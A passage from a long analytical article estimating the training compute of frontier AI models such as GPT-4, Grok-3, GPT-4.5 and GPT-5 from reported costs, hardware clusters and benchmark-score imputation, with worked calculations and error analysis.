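| Renting the hardware for the final run | about $60 million | *Report on frontier model training* | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss of hardware value over the model's whole development | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
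| Buying the hardware, plus salaries and other running costs | about $500 million | *Report on frontier model training* | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

Only the second row correctly pairs a rental price with the cost of renting chips for the final run. The largest result is 20 times the smallest, although all five costs describe the same model. When a chief executive says in an interview what a model cost "to train", it is often unclear which row applies. Even if the figure excludes salaries and purchases, it may include experiments and failed runs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2.

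Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, from company comments suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". The estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a central value of 3.4 × 10²⁵, close to the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's list of large models does not give the dollar amount, chip price or utilization behind the range, but ordinary assumptions lead to similar numbers.

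For example, "a few tens of millions" could mean $20 million to $80 million. In a later estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used $1.50 to $3 per hour for the H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. The H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, and the usual range for utilization is 30% to 50%. The middle values on a logarithmic scale give:

$40 million / $2.12 × 3,600 × 990 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.39 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

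The inputs are uncertain by factors of 2, 1.4 and 1.3, which combine to a factor of about 2.3 and give a range of 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 5.9 × 10²⁵. The lower end is close to Epoch AI's, but the upper end is well below 10²⁶. Training in an 8-bit format could explain the gap, because it doubles the H100's peak speed and would roughly double the estimate. The cost contributes more uncertainty than the price and utilization together, so a reliable cost figure would narrow the range more than better information about the chips.

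These numbers also have some outside support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", and Epoch AI estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that model from its test scores. Test scores and reported cost are largely separate evidence, so their agreement is stronger support than agreement between two calculations from the GPT-4 leak.

Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral AI, took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It based this estimate on a reported training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out chips. If Mistral used H100s at 40% utilization, the training took about 7.7 million chip-hours.

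Using a named supplier's prices narrows the range of possible prices but may bias the result. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that customers could negotiate prices substantially below the published ones. If Mistral paid half the price that Epoch AI assumed, the same money bought twice as many chip-hours, and the model's training compute was 2.2 × 10²⁵. But if the reported cost also covered experiments, Epoch AI's estimate is too high. Epoch AI also used details of Mistral Large to estimate the training compute of Mistral Large 2, so some of any error would carry over to the second estimate.

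BLOOM allows a test of the cost method because its developers published chip-hours, speed and cost. They used 1.16 million A100-hours at 150 trillion FLOP/s per chip, for a total of 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Cottier and colleagues' cloud price for the run is about $1.71 per chip-hour. At that price, and assuming 40% utilization, an outsider who knew that the final run cost $1.2 million would have estimated 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, half the true figure. Mistakenly using the whole project's $3 million would have given a closer estimate, 7.9 × 10²³, because the overstated cost would have made up for the overstated price per chip-hour.

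### Estimates relative to another model

Developers sometimes compare a model's training compute with a competitor's. The startup Inflection AI said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with "40% of the compute of GPT-4". Taken literally, and using Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, this puts Inflection-2.5 at 0.4 × 2.1 × 10²⁵ = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI rejected that result. Inflection had reported 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous model, Inflection-2, and Inflection-2.5 did better on a range of tests. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the newer model had used at least as much compute and entered 10²⁵ FLOP. The adjustment is only 19%, but it puts Inflection-2.5 on Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP.

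The assumption is reasonable but not certain. A developer can improve a model with better data or training methods while using less compute, and Inflection may have done so. Epoch AI's entries also no longer match the 40% remark, since 10²⁵ is 48% of 2.1 × 10²⁵. If Inflection-2.5 used at least 10²⁵ FLOP and the 40% was exact, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵. That is above Epoch AI's central estimate but below geohot's 3 × 10²⁵, so the remark could instead have been a reason to raise the GPT-4 estimate.

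Inflection presumably knew its own training compute but, like everyone else outside OpenAI, may have had only an estimate for GPT-4. Recovering Inflection's figure requires taking 40% of the number it used for GPT-4, even if that number was wrong. If Inflection used the leaked 2.15 × 10²⁵, its own model took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and if it used 3 × 10²⁵, its model took 1.2 × 10²⁵. A better estimate of GPT-4's true compute would not show which number Inflection used.

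When the speaker does know both models, as a developer comparing two of its own would, any error in the reference figure carries over in full to the new estimate. If a GPT-4 estimate is 30% too low, every estimate calculated from it will also be 30% too low. These errors don't average out over many models, but they cancel in a comparison between two models whose estimates use the same GPT-4 figure.

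The same applies to anything measured in units of GPT-4. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. If GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the figure would be 16.

### Grok-3: indirect evidence from a known cluster

Indirect evidence can produce a fairly precise estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. It based this estimate on the training time, the available hardware, and statements from xAI and Musk. Epoch AI's list labels the Grok-3 estimate "High-precision" and the GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision".

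Epoch AI's database table *Compute-intensive models* has an entry, apparently for Grok-3, that lists the hardware as 100,000 H100s and is rated Confident. At 40% utilization, that many chips would take about 134 days to do 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a 16-bit format, compared with 179 days at 30% and 108 days at 50%.

The number format adds some uncertainty. According to Patel and Nishball, AI companies were reaching utilizations of up to 40% in 16-bit formats and 35% in 8-bit formats on H100s. The chip's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit formats, so at these utilizations 8-bit training would do 1.75 times as many operations in the same time. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.2 because of the number of chips, 1.3 each because of the length of the run and the utilization, and 1.75 because of the format, the square-root rule gives a combined factor of 2. This is within the factor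 of 3 that a Confident rating allows.

The estimate for Grok-3 improves on the one for GPT-4 mainly because the number of chips is better known. A cluster of this size needs about 150 megawatts of power and a very large building, which outsiders can notice. Patel and Nishball reported in June 2024, eight months before Grok-3's release, that xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis into a data centre. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had to allow for between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s.

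Outsiders have a harder time checking how many of the chips xAI used for this run and for how long. A company that advertises its cluster has a reason to quote the full number of chips, even if some were broken, held in reserve or busy with other work. If Grok-3's run used an average of 80,000 of the 100,000 chips, the estimate would fall to 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

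## 2024: estimates from benchmark scores

For many of the leading models of 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, outsiders had neither a credible chip count nor a reported cost. Test scores were much easier to find, because developers advertise their results on well-known benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and anyone with access to a model can rerun the tests. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so Epoch AI estimated compute from the scores, a method known as benchmark imputation.

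Epoch AI imputed the figures for seven of the 33 models it lists at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. These are the five models in the table, plus GLM-4-Plus from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (3.6 × 10²⁵) and GPT-4.5 from 2025 (6.4 × 10²⁵). For two more, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, Epoch AI combined imputation with information about the hardware. The table's middle column gives Epoch AI's own test results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

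| Model (first version) | Score on GPQA Diamond | Imputed training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 43% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

The two columns don't rise together because each estimate draws on several benchmarks.

### From a score to an amount of compute

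Epoch AI starts with models whose training compute is known and collects their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against the logarithm of compute. The curve is S-shaped because scores have a floor and a ceiling. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%, and no model can get more than 100%. To estimate the compute of another model, Epoch AI finds the point on each curve that matches the model's score and reads off the compute. The final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks.

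The simplest S-curve, with a floor of 0%, is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − m)))

where s is the score, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and a is the steepness. Solving for x gives the formula for imputation:

x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the known models score 25% at 10²⁴ FLOP, 50% at 10²⁵ and 75% at 10²⁶. Then m is 25 and a is about 1.1. For an unknown model that scores 60%:

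x = 25 + ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 1.1 ≈ 25.37

This corresponds to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If two other benchmarks gave 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵, the median of the three estimates would still be 2.3 × 10²⁵. One unusual result has little effect on the median, which would stay the same even if the highest estimate were ten times as high.

The method works best in the middle of the curve. In the example, changing the score from 60% to 57% or 63% changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.3. But if the model had scored 95%, three more points would multiply the estimate by 7. A benchmark is therefore almost useless for imputation when it is nearly solved or when most models score near chance.

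Real benchmarks can be less sensitive to compute than this invented one. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, and that above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. It lists a standard deviation of 2.6 points for GPT-4o's score, which at that rate corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in compute.

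Scores on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rise faster with compute, by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but vary more between models trained with similar amounts. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 58% after training with 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 45% with almost five times as much. Extrapolating from the Llama score at 17 points per tenfold increase would put Qwen2.5-72B at 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 28 times too high. By using several benchmarks, Epoch AI's procedure came much closer, giving 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the true figure.

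### How the method did on models with known compute

Epoch AI tested the procedure by leaving out models with known compute, fitting the curves to the rest, and estimating the missing models' compute from their scores. In one test it left out all three Llama 3 models at once.

| Left out of the fit | Model estimated | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
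| Qwen2 | Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | too low by a factor of 1.5 |
| Llama 3 family | 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | too low by a factor of 2.1 |
| Llama 3 family | 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family | 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

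Over all the data points, the mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. This interval most plausibly describes the spread of individual errors, which would mean that about one estimate in twenty was off by more than a factor of 5. Because 2.2 is an average error, applying it to a single estimate gives a range too narrow to be a 90% interval. A factor of 5 is safer and gives a range of 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4o.

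In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gave GPT-4o a narrower 80% interval of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the distribution is log-normal, the 90% interval extends a factor of 2.8 above and below the median. The imputed figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is near the top of the 80% interval. The errors in the validation test are too large to justify such a narrow range, so it needs support from other evidence, such as how many chips OpenAI had.

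The table covers only six models from three developers. The estimate for Llama 3 405B also rose by a factor of 1.8, from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵, when the two smaller Llama models were left out of the fit as well, even though its benchmark scores were the same.

Even the "known" figures contain some error. For Llama 3 70B, the validation uses an operation count of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI's table of benchmark results gives 7.9 × 10²⁴. The second figure is a compromise between that count and a higher estimate from chip-hours. Epoch AI also gives Mistral Large as an example of a model with known compute, although it had estimated that model's compute from a reported cost.

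A more serious problem is that all six models have open weights and developers who published enough detail to calculate the compute, but Epoch AI used the method mainly on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose training methods are largely secret. Leaving out one open model at a time measures how much open models differ from one another, not whether closed models differ from them as a group. Such a difference would push all the imputed figures in the same direction.

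A larger sample of open models would not solve this. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used 77 models from 21 families to study how capability rises with compute. All were open, because calculating their training compute required parameter and token counts.

### Why better training looks like more compute

As with Inflection-2.5, higher scores may come from better data or algorithms instead of more compute. Imputation counts these improvements as extra compute, so it overestimates the compute of any model that is more efficient than the ones used to fit the curves. For example, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI, while Llama 3 70B scored 38% with about eight times the compute.

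Work on the speed of algorithmic progress gives an idea of how large this bias can be. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k within three Llama families, because models in the same family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

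Imputation therefore overestimates a model's compute by a factor of about six if its training methods are a year ahead of the reference models', and by a factor of about 2.4 if they are six months ahead. The annual factor is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50. Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which was 0.20 for the Llama 2 family but only 0.12 for Llama 3.1.

Ho and colleagues were measuring algorithmic progress, not imputing compute, but their numbers show how imputing compute from scores can go wrong. They scored GPT-4o 0.17 above GPT-4. If OpenAI's methods had not improved, GPT-4o would have needed 2.8 times GPT-4's compute, or about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If b instead rose at the average rate over the 14 months between the two releases, GPT-4o needed only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of GPT-4's compute. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether GPT-4o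 took more or less compute to train than GPT-4.

Updates to the same model can have a similar effect. Epoch AI measured 45% on GPQA Diamond for the February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 58% for the September version. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the later version would seem to have used 12 times as much. Google is unlikely to have done that much extra training under the same name, so better post-training is a more plausible explanation.

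Developers can also train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by August 2024 Flash scored 50% on GPQA Diamond, higher than the first version of Pro. Flash's scores partly reflect the compute that Google used for Pro. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* leaves open whether a small model's compute total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. Dario Amodei has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its imputed figure doesn't have this problem. For most closed models, outsiders don't know whether a larger model was involved.

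Developers might also train their models to do well on particular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, a difference that could be due to chance. If it were real, it would still matter for imputation, because 0.12 units correspond to a factor of 2 in compute at the average value of k.

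### Fitting only efficient models

Epoch AI tried to reduce this bias by leaving inefficient models out of the fit. It first fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models, then kept only models that scored at least as high as that curve predicted for their compute. It reasoned that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were probably more efficient than Llama 3. Removing the less efficient models raises the curve, so a given score corresponds to less compute.

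This only partly solves the problem, because a closed model could be more efficient than any model in the reference group. DeepSeek-V2 was efficient enough to be included in the group, but when it was left out, the method overestimated its training compute by a factor of 4.6. If OpenAI or Anthropic had a similar efficiency advantage over the reference models in 2024, their imputed figures would be too high by about the same factor.

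For older models, the restriction could instead make estimates too low. GPT-4 came out more than a year before Llama 3 and scored only 33% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, five points below Llama 3 70B. Extrapolating from Llama 3 70B with the 12-point slope gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-4, a seventh of the estimate from its hardware. GPT-4 Turbo also came out before Llama 3. If it was less efficient than the reference models, its imputed 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is too low.

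The reference group also goes out of date. Epoch AI did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the other models, and progress in the meantime would have made the estimate too high. Epoch AI still placed the model above 10²⁵ FLOP, because Google DeepMind had enough hardware for a run of that size and the model scored at least as high as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Imputed figures can't be used to study benchmark scores

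Suppose a researcher is measuring how much benchmark scores improve with compute and includes GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI inferred that figure from GPT-4o's scores, using the same relationship the researcher is trying to measure. The point will therefore lie near the existing curves and make the relationship look stronger, although it adds no new information about compute.

Imputing GPT-4o's training compute from benchmark scores assumes that it turns compute into scores about as efficiently as the reference models. Calculating GPT-4o's efficiency from the imputed figure therefore just reproduces that assumption. This means readers can't use these estimates to check whether closed developers have better methods than open ones, which is the main thing they would need to know to correct the estimates.

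Epoch AI tells users to exclude compute figures imputed from benchmark scores from any analysis of benchmarks and compute. Its database has a field for the estimation method, filled in for 1,449 models, so users can filter out imputed figures. Epoch AI follows this rule in its own table of GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 results, leaving the compute for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet blank. The risk of including an imputed figure by mistake is greater when someone has copied it into another dataset without the label.

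### Reasoning models and video models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their scores on difficult problems. The extra computation happens each time someone uses the model, so it is not part of training compute. A curve fitted to ordinary models would therefore overestimate the training compute of reasoning models, so Epoch AI did not impute it for o1 or other reasoning models.

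Estimating training compute from benchmark scores could have produced a large error for o1-mini. Epoch AI measured 81% on MATH Level 5 for o1-mini, compared with 45% for Llama 3.1 405B. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 36-point difference would put o1-mini at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, because it is a small model. Extending a straight line this far is crude, but no reasonable curve would remove a discrepancy of a factor of 500.

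In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training for the o-series models took 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the additional training would add at most 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but puts them above 10²⁵ FLOP because they probably started from models at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and because their developers had the necessary hardware.

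Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2, and both companies had more computing resources, so Epoch AI placed the two models above 10²⁵ FLOP. This kind of comparison can suggest whether a model is above or below a threshold, but not how much compute it used. For the related Sora Turbo, Epoch AI used an 80% interval from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

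### Has a newer method replaced it?

The most obvious candidate to replace the separate curves for each benchmark is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, using the approach Ho and colleagues describe. A single curve of index against compute would be less affected by noise in individual tests. But Epoch AI did not design the index to estimate compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the index uses only benchmark scores as data and makes no assumptions about compute. A new version from November 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, improves the uncertainty estimates for the index, but a more precise capability score would not correct the bias from better training methods.

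Reasoning models would also complicate these estimates. According to Epoch AI, the highest index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. An estimator would need a separate curve for reasoning models, fitted to examples with known compute. Few such examples exist among the leading closed models. Compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

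Epoch AI does not appear to have adopted a replacement. Its documentation still describes the separate curves, and the latest entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, from July 2025, only extends the documentation to more models. When Epoch AI compared open and closed models on the index in 2026, its table had a training compute column but no figure for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released that May.

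## 2025: conflicting evidence on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August without disclosing the training compute of either. Outsiders can estimate GPT-4.5's compute from its benchmark scores, OpenAI's comparisons with GPT-4, and the chips OpenAI probably used. These estimates range from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of four. GPT-4.5 almost certainly took more compute to train than GPT-5 if the high figure is right, but the two models are too close to rank if the low figure is right.

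### GPT-4.5 from its benchmark scores

The figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5 comes from Epoch AI's list of large models. Epoch estimated it from test scores, as it did for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and others. It is only 1.7 times the figure for GPT-4o, although OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model.

Another entry on the list suggests that Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 was bigger than its listed figure implies. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and wrote that its scale could be comparable to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. But the list's figure for GPT-4.5 is less than half that estimate and a seventh of the figure for Grok-3.

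The imputed figure could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, and Epoch AI's reason for not imputing a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro also applies to a model released that late.

But GPT-4.5 may also have gained unusually little from its compute on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks usually test. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on an OpenAI video about the training run, includes an OpenAI employee's remark that a shortage of data, more than compute, had begun to limit some aspects of training. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a common name for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's imputed figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an estimate based only on coding tests could have put GPT-4.5's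 training compute below that.

Other tests would have given a far higher estimate. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), reports a score of 71.4% for GPT-4.5 on the science questions of GPQA, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the difference corresponds to a factor of 30, which would put GPT-4.5 above 10²⁷ FLOP. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the score rose only from 30.7% to 38.0%. When estimates from different tests vary this much, their median depends heavily on which tests the estimator chose.

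### What OpenAI meant by "10x"

Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten gives 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Several remarks from OpenAI support the tenfold increase, but they do not all describe the same quantity.

OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 in its system card, a report on safety testing, as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Read literally, this means that OpenAI could now get the same result with less than a tenth of the compute, but it doesn't tell us how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5. OpenAI began the same sentence by saying that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted that line within hours, for unclear reasons.

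Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, came closer to giving an amount. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, he placed GPT-4.5 at the "next order of magnitude". But when he explained how OpenAI chooses names, he spoke of an order of magnitude in compute "and in efficiency improvements". If the tenfold increase combines the two, operations increased less than tenfold. For example, with a threefold increase in operations and a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency, GPT-4.5 would have used about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, very close to the imputed figure.

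According to *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and needed more compute than one cluster could supply. This is the best evidence that the tenfold increase was mostly raw compute, because an efficiency gain would not have required more clusters.

Someone in the same video explained that OpenAI treats each whole version number as a hundredfold increase in compute, which makes half a version a tenfold one. The convention is loose, because the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was smaller than that. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay comparing GPT-4.5's scores with what its compute would predict, gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, and Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 70 times that, rather than 100. On a logarithmic scale, half of a 70-fold step is a factor of 8.4, which would put GPT-4.5 at 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

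### GPT-4.5 from its hardware

When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending, it calculated the cost of GPT-4.5 from the number of chips and the length of the training run, because it had more evidence about these than about the number of operations. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on an outside estimate. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024.

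With the usual 30% to 50% for utilization and the H100's 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.39 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Multiplying all the low values gives 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and multiplying all the high values gives 7 × 10²⁶. If the errors are independent, the square-root rule combines the inputs' uncertainty factors of 1.58, 1.35 and 1.29 into a factor of 1.83, which gives a narrower range of 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶.

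This is an 80% interval, because Epoch AI's inputs are 10th and 90th percentiles. On a bell curve, a 90% interval is 1.28 times as wide, which raises the factor to 2.2 and widens the range to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶. This conversion also assumes that the utilization range is an 80% interval.

Three facts about the run could move the estimate outside what these inputs allow:

- OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. If some of the chips were at other sites, a count based on Goodyear may be too low.
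- The run started badly. *GPT 4.5* includes a recollection that the projected time to completion fell from about two years to "something tangible" as engineers fixed problems. Chen also told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops its large runs, analyses them and restarts them. If utilization averaged 20% over the whole period, the estimate falls to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- OpenAI may have used a faster number format. *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement*, a blog post about the launch video, points to a mention of low-precision training. If most of the run used 8-bit numbers, the estimate rises by a factor of about 1.75, to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

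Training used either one number format or the other, as with the medical model MedBERT, so the likely values could form two separate clusters, with the centre of the range, 2.6 × 10²⁶, falling between them.

### Weighing the three estimates

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 4, which the uncertainty in the estimates could explain. Suppose the imputed figure is accurate within a factor of 5 and the hardware figure within a factor of 2.2. If both estimates are unbiased, independent and log-normal, they should differ by at least a factor of 4 about one time in five.

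A standard way to combine independent estimates is to average their logarithms, weighting each by 1/(log k)², where k is the factor within which the estimate is accurate. An estimate with half the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale therefore counts four times as much. The table uses a k of 3.4 for the tenfold estimate, which combines an assumed factor of 2.7 for the GPT-4 figure with an assumed factor of 2 for the multiple of ten.

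| Evidence for GPT-4.5 | Central estimate (FLOP) | Within a factor of | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 14% |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 | 25% |
| Hardware and time | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 | 61% |
| Weighted average | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 | |

Leaving out the benchmark estimate raises the average only to 2.4 × 10²⁶, so the result doesn't depend much on how much one trusts imputation. But the combined factor of 1.8 is too optimistic, because the calculation assumes each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and there are specific reasons to think the benchmark estimate is too low for this model. The calculation also ignores the question about number formats.

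The imputed figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP can be right only if some of the hardware evidence is badly wrong. At typical utilization, a run of that size would have needed only about 16,000 H100s for 122 days. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run in Epoch AI's ranges, utilization would have been only 21%. This is possible, since Beam's developers reported 21% for their own run, but every input would have to take an unfavourable value at once.

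Cost gives a rough check, though these figures also come from Epoch AI. The central hardware inputs amount to about 185 million chip-hours, which would cost $390 million at $2.12 an hour. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it put at about $500 million. The same article uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training. At the same hourly price and utilization, even $200 million would have paid for 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the imputed figure.

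A central estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP fits the evidence best, and the wider range based on the hardware estimate is safer than the range based on the average. The figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ in Epoch AI's list is better read as a record of how GPT-4.5 scored on tests.

### GPT-5 from parameters and tokens

Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5. This would make GPT-5 the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor. According to Transformer, continuing the earlier trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training.

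Epoch AI attributes this to a change in training methods. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made additional post-training far more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten and still get the same performance. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model, and competition left it little time to try the new methods on a large one.

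This explains why OpenAI might have trained a smaller model but doesn't give its size. For that, Epoch AI used an operation count, which it described in a thread of social media posts. It assumed about 100 billion active parameters and at least 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Since 30 trillion tokens is a minimum, Epoch AI put its median for pre-training higher, near 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to 50 trillion tokens. It then added 10% to 200% of that compute for reinforcement learning. If the pre-training figure is right, the total is between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI chose a central estimate near 5 × 10²⁵ and thought the total was probably below 10²⁶.

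The range for reinforcement learning is wide because developers were increasing the compute they used for it so quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 10% after four months and 200% after just over nine. GPT-5 came out about eleven months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, so a few months' difference in when OpenAI fixed its training plan could account for most of the range.

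None of these inputs comes from OpenAI. The operation count worked well for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta had published the parameter and token counts. For GPT-5, the same formula multiplies guesses for both counts, then adds a third guess.

### Could GPT-5 have used ten times as much?

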